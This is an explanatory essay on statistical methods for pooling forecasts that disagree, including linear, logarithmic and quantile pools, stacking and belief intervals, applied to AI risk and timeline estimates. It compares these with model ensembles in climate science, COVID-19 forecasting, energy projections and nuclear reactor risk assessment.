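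The groups' summaries also give a direct sign that they arranged the same events differently. A reader commenting on the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the concerned group began its own summary with the point that "non-extinction requires many things to go right". The sceptics' summary of the concerned position left this out. The same structural choice separates Soares's argument from Carlsmith's chain, and eight weeks of discussion had not made it fully explicit.

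Writing out both models would let the groups see which part of the gap comes from weights and which from numbers. It would not help with the wording effects in Grace and colleagues' survey, where randomly chosen groups gave different answers about the same event. It might not remove social influence either. For each side in the collaboration, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because a change of mind among trusted peers would signal important new evidence, but they could not rule out that people follow their group.

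## How to combine models that disagree

Anyone who has to act on conflicting forecasts needs a way to combine them, even if that means picking one and ignoring the rest. Suppose three models put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 50%, and nobody has a reason to trust any one of them more than the others.

The linear pool is the arithmetic average of the probabilities, about 20% here. The logarithmic pool converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), and takes their geometric average. The odds here are 1/99, 1/9 and 1, and the cube root of their product is 0.104, or a probability of about 9%. The median is 10%. The table shows what happens when one of the models changes its estimate.

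| Estimates | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 9.4% | 10% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 2.2% | 10% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 33.7% | 17.8% | 10% |

The linear pool depends mostly on the highest estimate, so it hardly changes when the lowest falls from 1% to 0.01%. The same drop cuts the logarithmic pool by three quarters, and a single estimate of zero would reduce it to zero. The median stays the same in both cases. This protects it against outliers, but it also excludes extreme estimates that good evidence supports.

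Switching from the linear to the logarithmic pool cuts the risk in the first row by more than half. Adding dates to Carlsmith's chain changed the model's structure but cut the risk by only a third.

### Combining timelines

A timeline is a whole distribution, so there are more ways to average it. The linear pool averages the models' probabilities that AI will have reached the milestone by each date. Quantile averaging averages the models' dates at each percentile, so the combined 10% date is the average of their 10% dates. The logarithmic pool multiplies the models' densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result.

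The table shows the results of applying these rules to the three models used earlier to divide the variance. The models are equally weighted and bell-shaped, with mean dates of 2029, 2032 and 2040 and standard deviations of two, four and eight years, respectively.

| Rule | Median date | 90% interval | Chance of no milestone by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2031.6 | 2025.8–2048.3 | 9% |
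| Quantile averaging | 2033.7 | 2026.0–2041.3 | 0.8% |
| Median date at each percentile | 2032.0 | 2025.7–2038.6 | 0.06% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2030.1 | 2025.1–2035.1 | Less than 0.0001% |

The rules give similar earliest plausible dates but very different late ones. The logarithmic pool requires a date to be plausible in every model, so the narrow 2029 model rules out nearly everything after 2040.

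*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) explains the assumption behind each kind of average. The linear pool treats the models as alternative futures and keeps the differences between them, while quantile averaging treats them as noisy estimates of one distribution and so averages the differences away.

They tested both quantile averaging and the linear pool on a simulated epidemic among 1,000 people, using four models that differed over whether immunity fades. If immunity doesn't fade, at most 1,000 people can fall ill. If it does, the disease either dies out after 500 to 1,000 cases or persists and causes 1,500 to 2,000. Quantile averaging produced a forecast with a probability peak between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, in the gap between the two likely outcomes. The linear pool scored better on 84% of simulated outcomes.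 For the number of cases in the worst week, which hardly depends on whether immunity fades, quantile averaging did slightly better. It scored better 71% of the time when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates.

The dispute over time horizons resembles the one over immunity. If one curve puts the Automated Coder in 2028 and another in 2049, averaging the dates gives about 2038, which may be unlikely under both curves.

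If every model's stated uncertainty is already right, the linear pool is too wide unless the models are identical. Forecasters can reduce this problem by trimming, or dropping the highest and lowest probabilities at each date before averaging. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, report that linear pools tend to be too wide for short-term epidemic forecasts. For longer-term COVID-19 projections, where the individual models were more overconfident, a trimmed linear pool did best.

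### The dispute over the geometric mean of odds

Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of Epoch AI, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default for combining probabilities, partly because of its accuracy. When Ville Satopää and colleagues compared ways of combining 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had an average squared error of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. The gap is small, and giving more weight to recent forecasts improved accuracy more than changing the type of average did.

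Sevilla's second reason is a property called external Bayesianity. If all the experts agree on how strongly new evidence should change the odds, it shouldn't matter whether they update before or after pooling their estimates. Suppose two experts give probabilities of 10% and 50%, and new evidence multiplies the odds by nine. The geometric mean of odds gives 75% in either order. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 79% if they pool first and 70% if they update first.

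This argument is weaker than it looks because it keeps the experts' weights fixed. Suppose the evidence had a 90% chance of appearing if the event was coming and a 10% chance otherwise. The expert who gave the event a 50% chance should have given the evidence a 50% chance too, and the other expert should have given it only 18%. If we adjust the experts' weights in proportion to these probabilities, the arithmetic mean is 79% whether we average before or after updating on the evidence.

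He also argues that the arithmetic mean wastes information. If an outsider gives 10% and a well-informed insider gives 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%. If the insider gives 0.01% instead, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls from about 1% to 0.3%.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that this sensitivity leads to bad decisions. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain, and another is a gamble for a prize worth 500. One expert puts the chance of winning at 10% and the other at 0.1%. The gamble's expected value is about 25 using the arithmetic mean of the probabilities and about 5 using the geometric mean of odds, so it beats the certain option only under the arithmetic mean. If the second expert lowers their estimate to 0.0000001%, the gamble is worth less than 10 under the geometric mean even with a prize a thousand times larger. Ord finds this absurd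 when one of the two experts still gives a 10% chance of winning.

Another of Ord's examples is a problem for both the arithmetic and geometric means. Two experts put the annual chance that an institution will fail at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean implies a lifetime of about 20 years, and the geometric mean implies about 100. But the experts' estimates imply lifetimes of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505. Ord would work out the consequences under each estimate first, then average those.

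The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds a logical objection. Three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of the first outcome depends on whether anyone asked about the other two. Researchers surveying AI risk would have this problem if they asked some people about catastrophe as a whole and others about misuse and loss of control separately.

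Sevilla accepted part of the criticism. He now recommends the arithmetic mean for models that start from mutually exclusive assumptions, such as one timeline for AI built with today's methods and another for AI built by copying a brain. He keeps the geometric mean of odds as his default for combining estimates from people who have each weighed all the considerations.

### Rival structures and judges with different evidence

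If exactly one of several structures is right, probability theory settles the matter. The probability of a catastrophe X is

P(X) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where wᵢ is the probability that structure i is right and pᵢ is the risk if it is. This is the linear pool. Whitfill and Wu's two versions of the compute bottleneck are rivals of this kind, since research output can't depend only on raw compute and also only on the number of near-frontier experiments.

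Usually, though, every structure may be wrong, so the formula needs another term, w₀p₀, for everything nobody has modelled. In the opening example, suppose each model gets a weight of 25% and "none of these" gets the remaining 25%. The three models contribute 15 percentage points to the risk, and the total is between 15% and 40%, depending on the risk in the unmodelled case. A linear pool of published models leaves out w₀p₀, which is the same as assuming that the risk in the unmodelled case equals the models' average.

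When experts have different evidence, sometimes no average of their estimates is right. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, and two experts each find independent evidence that lowers their probability to 25%. Each piece of evidence divides the odds by three, so together they divide them by nine, and the right answer is 10%. If everyone had started at 10% instead and both experts had moved up to 25%, the right answer would be 50%, so the same two estimates can need correcting in opposite directions.

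A geometric mean fits better when some judges know everything the others know and more. One reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who watched the same process for different lengths of time. Those who watched longer tended to give more extreme probabilities, and the logarithmic pool gave them more influence. A lottery example shows the same advantage. If nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and one puts it at one in ten, the linear pool gives an absurd 1%.

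AI forecasts mix the two situations. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland had much the same evidence in August 2026, and each had already allowed for rival model structures. They put the chance of an Automated Coder by early 2030 at about 90%, 60% and 50% respectively. The linear pool is 67%, the logarithmic pool 70% and the median 60%, so the choice of method matters little here. It matters much more when combining estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which differ by factors of a hundred.

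### Letting the data set the weights

Equal weights are only a starting point. Bayesian model averaging is a linear pool that takes its weights from data:

weight of model k ∝ (prior probability of model k) × P(data | model k)

Bayesian model averaging gives more weight to models that made the observed data more likely. This works well when one of the candidates is true. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which none is. The data come from a bell curve centred at 3.4, and the eight candidates are bell curves of the same shape centred at the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The nearest two, at 3 and 4, are off by 0.4 and 0.6. Each observation typically multiplies the odds of the model at 3 over the model at 4 by about 1.1, so after 100 observations the odds are about 22,000 to 1. Bayesian averaging then puts almost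 all the weight on the model at 3, even though it is false.

Models that are equally wrong can produce the same false certainty. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers two models of a coin, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with 80%. If the coin is fair, neither model is better, but each flip multiplies the odds by four in favour of one or the other. In 37% of runs of 100 flips, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least ten, which puts the odds at a million to one or more in favour of one of two equally bad models. According to *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018), this problem explains why Bayesian methods so often produce unjustified confidence in one evolutionary tree over another.

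Bayesian weights also depend on choices that barely affect a model's predictions. When the data already constrain a parameter tightly, widening its prior range tenfold hardly changes the model's fit but cuts the model's weight by a factor of about ten. AI modellers set many such ranges by judgement.

Stacking ignores the question of which model is true and looks for the mixture that predicts best. The forecaster fits each model to all the data except one observation, records the probability it gives to the missing observation, and repeats this for every observation. The weights are those that maximise

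(1/n) · Σᵢ log(Σₖ wₖ · P(yᵢ | the other data, model k))

where the weights are at least zero and add up to one. In Yao and colleagues' example, stacking keeps a mixture. Putting 60% on the model at 3 and 40% on the model at 4, for instance, gives the correct average of 3.4. It did better than Bayesian averaging except with very little data.

Stacking also handles copies better than Bayesian averaging does. When Yao and colleagues added more copies of the model at 4, its share of the Bayesian weight grew and the predictions got worse, while stacking's predictions stayed the same. An equal-weighted linear pool also overcounts copies. It would give the AI Futures Model and METR's simplified version of it a full share of the weight each, even though one is derived from the other.

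For these reasons, stacking suits a field where nobody believes any of the models is exactly right. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) proposes stacking for a system in which a language model writes the candidate models, because there is no reason to expect any of them to be true.

### Why AI models can't yet earn their weights

Stacking needs observed outcomes, and AI forecasters have almost none for the milestones they care about. Yao and colleagues found that stacking's estimates of predictive accuracy were poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter. By that standard, stacking would need at least 165 outcomes for the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, and at least 40 for METR's version, which has eight. These figures are only a rough guide, because the rule is for parameters fitted to data and many of these come from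 judgement.

Forecasters could test the models on short-term questions instead, but rival models usually give similar answers to them. Suppose one model gives each of a series of independent events a 60% chance, another gives 50%, and the first is right. It would typically take about 114 events for the evidence to favour the first by ten to one.

Another obstacle is that many forecasts are conditional, like the AI Futures Project's forecasts for the fastest feasible development. If governments slow development, nobody will observe the date the model was meant to predict. Howerton and colleagues describe the same difficulty with epidemic projections that assume a particular policy. They argue that when outcomes can't guide the choice of a rule for combining models, forecasters should pick the one whose assumptions match the reason the models differ. They also note that equal weights have worked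 surprisingly well in many fields.

### What AI forecasters do

The AI Futures Project combines model structures with a weighted linear pool. In its August 2026 forecast, each of the three forecasters chose weights for the time-horizon, uplift and revenue anchors, and the model mixed the resulting distributions. They gave the most weight to uplift, although time horizons are easier to measure. Their reasons are sensible but don't include a record of successful predictions.

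The forecasters then adjusted the result for errors the model might contain. Such an adjustment is often an unstated linear pool. Halstead, for example, would have got about the same reduced chances of an Automated Coder by 2030 and 2035 by giving a 20% weight to a second model in which those chances were 20% and 40%. Stating the adjustment this way would let critics ask whether a model with such low chances is plausible and whether it deserves that weight.

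Halstead came closer to doing this for takeoff. To allow for AI that designs and makes hardware, he gave each simulated takeoff a maximum length, drawn with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, he gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum length of six months. The numbers are guesses, but readers can see which omission each one is meant to correct and substitute their own.

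### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability is the wrong format for a risk people know so little about. As an example, he asks how likely a six-sided die is to land on a star when someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

Based on the sides they have seen, the person might answer 1/3. But the evidence guarantees only one star, so the degree of *belief* is 1/6. Up to four sides could have a star, so the *plausibility* is 4/6. The gap between the two is the share of sides the person hasn't seen.

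Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as C/(C + N). Of two experts who both give a 25% risk, one might have a firm view of the odds (C = 0.25, N = 0.75, I = 0), while the other knows almost nothing (C = 0.001, N = 0.003, I = 0.996). In principle, the sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration could have had the same degree of belief in catastrophe and differed only about the evidence against it.

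Combining such judgements requires more rules. Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both multiply the parts on which independent experts agree. Where the experts contradict each other, Dempster's rule spreads the conflicting share over the other parts in proportion, while Yager's rule adds it to ignorance. Lohn works through an example with two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe.

| How the analyst reads the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
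|---|---|---|---|
| As ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| As certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| As certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As certainty, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As certainty, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| The same, if both experts used the same evidence | Logarithmic pool | 5.2% | 75% |

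The same two answers produce a degree of belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, so the analyst still has to choose a pooling rule. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming of his method, and that experts may be no better at stating belief than probability. The method is useful mainly because, before pooling, the analyst has to ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side and how much they don't know.

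### What a decision-maker gains and loses

Suppose a precaution costs 15 and would remove a risk of losing 100, and the three models from the opening example are equally likely to be right. The expected loss is about 20 under the linear pool and about 9 under the logarithmic pool, so the precaution is worth buying only under the linear pool. If it cost 5, it would be worth buying under both. Howerton and colleagues recommend checking whether every reasonable rule leads to the same decision, because if so, there is no need to settle which rule is best.

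For a bet like this one, the linear pool gives the same answer as averaging the expected losses under each model. But the pooled figure of 20% doesn't show how much it would be worth to find out which model is right. Someone who knew would buy the precaution only if the risk was 50%, which would lower their average cost from 15 to about 9. Research that settled the question would therefore be worth up to about 6, or 40% of the price of the precaution.

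An interval shows that there is something to learn, but it may not settle a decision. If belief is 3% and plausibility is 32%, the precaution may or may not be worth 15. The decision-maker has to add a principle, such as preparing for the worst plausible case, and that principle then determines the choice in place of a single probability.

Reducing a timeline forecast to one number loses even more information. Ord's example in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* is Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast of when AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Most people who heard the median given as "four years" would have taken it to mean three to five. The forecast implied a 28% chance that such AI would arrive in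 the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have had about a two in three chance of planning for the wrong term.

Ord suggests planning for the whole range of plausible dates. Governments should prepare more for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least ready for it. People who already work on AI risk may make the opposite mistake and neglect projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field. Ord gives a one in five chance that AI will transform the world within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value. He warns against picking whichever plausible date is most convenient, and against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up,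 which probably won't happen until it is too late to prepare.

Planning for a broad timeline has drawbacks too. It spreads money and effort over futures that need different preparations, and some of that effort is wasted if the timeline is broader than the evidence warrants. The planner also still has to choose weights. The five-year book that keeps 80% of its value on Ord's timeline would keep less than half on Kokotajlo's, if AI that matched top experts transformed the world as soon as it arrived.

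## How model ensembles fared in climate, epidemics, energy and nuclear safety

Most AI milestones haven't been reached yet, so the best evidence on how well the spread among models measures uncertainty comes from other fields. The table briefly answers three questions about each field.

| What the models forecast | Did the outcome fall inside the spread? | Did combining the models help? | Did they miss together? |
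|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming up to 2017 | Yes, with misses on both sides | Not tested on these projections | Mostly not |
| US COVID-19 deaths, 2020–21 | Usually, but less often than stated | Yes, the combined forecast ranked first | Yes, when deaths rose or fell fast |
| US energy use in 2000 | Barely, at the bottom edge | Only against the highest forecasts | Yes, nearly all were too high |
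| Damage to reactor cores | Disputed | Nobody combined them | Probably, by leaving out the same kinds of accident |

### Climate projections with the wrong emissions

A climate model needs a forecast of radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. A projection can therefore fail because of an input error, where the forecast of forcing is wrong, or because the model responds wrongly to the correct forcing.

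In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with measured warming. Each comparison ran from the projection's publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. Ten projections were consistent with the measurements, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference between projected and measured warming included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

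They then compared the warming per unit of forcing in each model with the same ratio in the real climate:

implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from doubling carbon dioxide. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

James Hansen's 1988 projection, which featured in testimony to the US Congress, shows how the correction works. Its middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%. Roughly half of that error came from the inputs. Forcing in the scenario grew 27% faster than it really did, mainly because Hansen's team overestimated future levels of methane and halocarbons (gases such as those used in refrigeration). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

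The rise from 10 to 14 overstates the effect of the correction. Hausfather and his colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. The corrected test is also easier to pass because past forcing is uncertain.

Some projections scored worse after the correction. One from 1970 scored 0.91 on temperature but only 0.41 once corrected. Like several others of its time, it assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing at once, which ignores the heat that the oceans absorb and exaggerates the warming. It also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, so the two errors cancelled. An AI timeline model could likewise get a date right because its errors cancel, with equations that would fail on the next milestone.

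Hausfather and his colleagues found no systematic bias towards too much or too little warming in the 17 projections. This is good evidence that the models had the main physics right, although the projections are not all independent, since five come from two papers by Hansen's group.

### Climate models that ran too hot

The sixth generation of climate models, released around 2020, produced warming estimates that spread further at the high end than those of earlier models. In Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*, Hausfather says that about 20% of them warm by 5°C or more when carbon dioxide doubles. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) gives two proposed causes, stronger feedback from clouds and a different treatment of aerosols, the fine particles that mostly cool the climate. More detailed equations widened the spread. BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some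 Climate Models Running Red Hot* reports that these models included more sophisticated treatments of ice, water and clouds.

Climate scientists had usually weighted every model equally, a practice they call model democracy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) abandoned it for temperature projections in its sixth assessment. It instead published "assessed" warming, which combines the models' results with other evidence. *Too Hot To Be True* (Lange, 2022) lists that evidence: ancient climates, measurements of surface temperature and ocean heat, and models of individual physical processes. Based on this evidence, the models that projected the most warming probably overestimated it.

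Suppose eight climate models project 3°C of warming for a doubling of CO2 and two project 5.5°C. The equal-weighted average is 3.5°C. If new evidence justifies giving each of the two hotter models a quarter of the normal weight, the average falls to about 3.1°C. The range is still 3 to 5.5°C, so someone who judges uncertainty by the range alone would miss the effect of that evidence.

In *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and others asked the rest of the field to follow the IPCC. That is harder for people who study local effects. As Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* explains, they need daily extremes or rainfall from complete model runs, not just an assessed global temperature.

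Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) objected in *Climate impact assessments should not discount `hot' models*, a letter to the same journal. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* also defends the hot runs as a way to explore what would happen if sensitivity were very high. This is a good reason to keep such runs for planning, but it doesn't make high sensitivity more likely. A planner can give a model a low weight in the forecast and still use it to test whether a sea wall would hold.

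### A combined forecast of COVID-19 deaths

Epidemics offer a much better test of combining models, because new outcomes arrive every week. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts in April 2020. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, by May 2022 it had collected forecasts from 110 models and combined the latest ones into an ensemble forecast each week.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models, including the ensemble and two simple benchmarks, over 79 weeks. They scored forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead with a measure that penalises both wide intervals and outcomes outside them. Their baseline used the latest week's deaths as its forecast and based its uncertainty on past week-to-week changes.

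The ensemble had the lowest error, 39% below the baseline, but the best single model was close behind at 37% below. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble's main advantage was consistency. It ranked in the top half for more than three quarters of its forecasts, although it was the single best forecast less often than any other model. Different models led in different phases of the pandemic, and nobody could have known in advance which to pick.

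The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes, so they missed twice as often as they should have. The median model in the comparison had intervals that contained only 79% of outcomes, so they missed about four times as often as they should have.

The models made similar errors when the epidemic changed direction, generally forecasting too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered less than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan the intervals covered at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. A shared assumption probably explains some of these errors, since only seven of the 28 models explicitly allowed social distancing and other behaviour to change during the forecast period.

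In its worst week for four-week forecasts, in early December 2020, the ensemble did worse than 15 of 26 other models. But Cramer and colleagues warn against judging models only on such moments, because that would reward a model that constantly predicts dramatic change.

Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Two teams forecast deaths in every state 20 weeks ahead, with errors about three to four times as large as at one week. Most of the growth in error came from forecasts that were too low. For most models, coverage hardly changed between one and four weeks, but during the waves it was worse at four. At longer horizons, coverage stayed level or fell. The models became more useful relative to the naive baseline, however, with 11 beating it at one week and 19 at four.

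### Energy forecasts that were nearly all too high

In the 1960s and 1970s, forecasters often estimated how much energy the United States would use in 2000. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compares a government summary of dozens of these forecasts with actual use, which was at the very bottom of the range. The country used about 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a million trillion joules), or 105 according to Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use* (2002). The table shows four forecasts that Craig and his colleagues discuss.

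| Forecast | Method | Exajoules in 2000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | Economic and technical analysis | 141 | +37% |
| Dupree and West, 1972 | Steady growth of 3.6% a year | 201 | +95% |
| Dupree, 1975 | The same forecast, revised after the 1973 oil embargo | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | Statistical model of the economy | 168 | +63% |

Averaging the four forecasts would not have helped. Their average is about 171 exajoules, which is 66% too high, and a forecast picked at random from the table would be off by the same amount on average. The oil price models that Draper studied had the same problem.

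For decades, American energy use had risen in step with the economy, and many forecasters assumed this would continue. After the 1973 oil embargo, higher prices and new policies led people and companies to use energy more efficiently, and energy use no longer kept pace with the economy. A forecaster who expected the old relationship to hold would have been wrong with any reasonable estimate of economic growth.

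The structural error in Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast is unusually clear because they got the prices about right. They assumed oil at roughly $25 a barrel and electricity at about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the actual averages in 2000, and still overestimated energy use by more than 60%. Later researchers found that models of this kind reach the right total only with energy prices several times higher than the real ones. They attributed this to how the models handled technology, which didn't allow the economy to generate its own improvements in efficiency. Hansen's case was nearly the reverse, since the inputs were wrong but the model's response to them was roughly correct.

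The government's summary left out an efficiency-based scenario by the physicist Amory Lovins that predicted total energy use almost exactly. But his scenario had energy use falling at the end of the century, when it was rising by 1.7% a year, and it included no nuclear power. The accuracy of his total is therefore weak evidence that he understood the energy system better than everyone else, and better evidence that the official range was too narrow.

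Early accuracy can also be misleading. The 1963 forecast was about right for 1980, because growth was faster than forecast before the embargo and slower afterwards, but it was 37% too high for 2000.

*Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) examined official US projections for 1990 made three, five and seven years earlier, each covering about 180 energy quantities. The projections were too high about as often as they were too low. So the upward bias in the 1970s was specific to a set of long-range forecasts that shared an assumption.

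A more elaborate model did not necessarily contain more information. Using a hand calculator and a few key inputs, the analyst Will Keepin reproduced almost exactly the results of a multimillion-dollar study by an international research institute. He concluded that the study's projections were opinion, because they followed directly from its modellers' assumptions. When the simpler timeline model similarly agreed with the AI Futures Model, METR's researcher instead took the agreement as a sign of robustness, though the two models share untested assumptions.

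### Calculated and counted reactor accidents

Serious reactor accidents are rare, so regulators rely heavily on calculation. In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the combinations of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each part fails, multiply the estimates within each combination, and add the results across combinations. Each combination is a conjunctive model like Carlsmith's chain, and the list as a whole is disjunctive.

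*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) describes how multiplying failure probabilities as if the failures were independent can badly underestimate risk. The Fukushima plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing that year would be about one in 100 billion. In 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of them at once.

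*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a 2016 paper from the US nuclear regulator by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, compares calculated frequencies of core-damage accidents with the accident record. For 61 American reactors, the calculations give one accident per 10,000 to 250,000 reactor-years, with an average of about one per 20,000. Published counts of actual accidents give one per 500 to 10,000 reactor-years, so the two ranges meet only at one per 10,000.

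The counts depend on which accidents and which reactors a researcher includes.

| What the researcher counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reactor that ever supplied a power grid | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |
| Commercial reactors where a significant amount of fuel melted | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 |
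| Only accidents with the highest international severity rating | 4 | 14,500 | 3,600 |
| Only reactors with containments like those at Fukushima | 3 | 1,900 | 630 |
| Only American light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 3,800 |

Raju counts the three damaged reactors at Fukushima separately because each contributes its own operating years to the total. This is correct for calculating the average rate of damage per reactor. But one tsunami caused all three accidents, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence about how often such disasters begin.

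*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* measures accidents by cost rather than core damage. It estimates that, with 388 reactors running, there is a 50% chance of an accident at least as expensive as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

Siu and colleagues object that all global counts treat reactors as interchangeable. Designs, sites and rules differ, and calculated frequencies vary more than tenfold even within the United States. Plants have also changed since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. How much the industry has learned is disputed. Rose and Sweeting, who counted one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, found that learning had little or no effect, depending on which list of accidents they used.

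A simple calculation shows how much the objection matters. If accidents strike independently at the calculated American average of one per 20,000 reactor-years, the American record should contain 0.19 accidents, and the chance of at least one is 17%, so a single accident is not very surprising. If the same rate applied worldwide, the chance of six or more would be about one in 7,000. If we count only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, as one accident each, the chance of three or more would be 4%. The world's reactors as a group have almost certainly been less safe than the American calculations imply for American plants. The record is much weaker evidence on whether those calculations are right for American plants.

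Raju tests bolder claims, the manufacturers' figures for three newer designs, which range from one to seven accidents per 10 million reactor-years. Even at the highest of these rates, the expected number of accidents over the whole history of nuclear power would be about 0.01. Raju rejects the figures with near certainty, and reports that the result holds even after allowing for steady improvements in safety. Still, the accidents happened in older reactors, so they discredit the method behind the figures more directly than they show how safe the new designs are.

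The calculations have been much better on parameters than on structure. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates of individual components generally match operating experience, as expected, since engineers estimate the rates from that experience. The larger corrections came from accident routes that earlier models had left out or barely covered. Analysts developed detailed fire models after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. They began to study shutdown periods closely after French researchers found that the risk during shutdown could be comparable to the risk at full power.

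The stated ranges do not reflect such surprises. They typically span a factor of ten or more, but cover only uncertainty about the parameters.

### Error bars on physical constants

Physicists have made their error bars too narrow, even though they measure quantities that don't change and use theories that work extremely well. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old published values of physical constants and particle properties with later, more precise ones. A 98% interval should miss 2% of the time, but among 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% missed. In seven smaller groups of measurements, between 7% and 57% missed, with a median of 14%. CCSP (2008), a draft US government report, presents this work alongside laboratory studies in which ordinary judgements missed between 5% and 50% of the time.

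Shlyakhter attributes the pattern to unsuspected systematic errors, such as a fault in the apparatus that affects every repetition. In the case he followed over time, measurements of how long a free neutron survives became far more accurate, but their errors did not shrink relative to the stated uncertainty.

He also fitted one family of curves to physical measurements, United Nations population projections and the official energy projections. For the projections, he treated the range between the low and high forecasts as a 68% interval. On a bell curve, an outcome lies more than three standard deviations from the estimate 0.3% of the time. On his fitted curves, that happens about 10% of the time for physical measurements and about a third of the time for population and energy. These figures understate how often large errors occur, because he had already removed the worst errors, including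 about a quarter of the energy projections.

Shlyakhter proposes widening new intervals by a safety factor based on past errors. His curves imply that 95% intervals should be about twice their stated width for physical measurements and about four times their stated width for population and energy projections. Using the factor means assuming that future forecasters will be as overconfident as past ones, and it doesn't indicate whether a particular forecast will be too high or too low.

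### What carries over to AI

Craig and his colleagues borrow four conditions for trusting a model's predictions: the system must be observable, its structure must stay constant over time, that structure must also stay constant when conditions outside the model change, and there must be plenty of accurate data. Long-range energy forecasts fail the two conditions about constant structure. Forecasts of transformative AI fail them too, since a new training method or a government ban could change how progress works. There is also almost no data on the AI milestones themselves.

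The case for an ensemble is therefore weaker for AI than for epidemics. The COVID-19 ensemble made thousands of forecasts and could be wrong in one state and right in the next, but the arrival of an Automated Coder is a single event. Combining timelines still protects a forecaster from relying on the worst model, but it can't provide the record of steady performance that the COVID-19 ensemble had. The epidemic models also failed together just when people most needed a warning.

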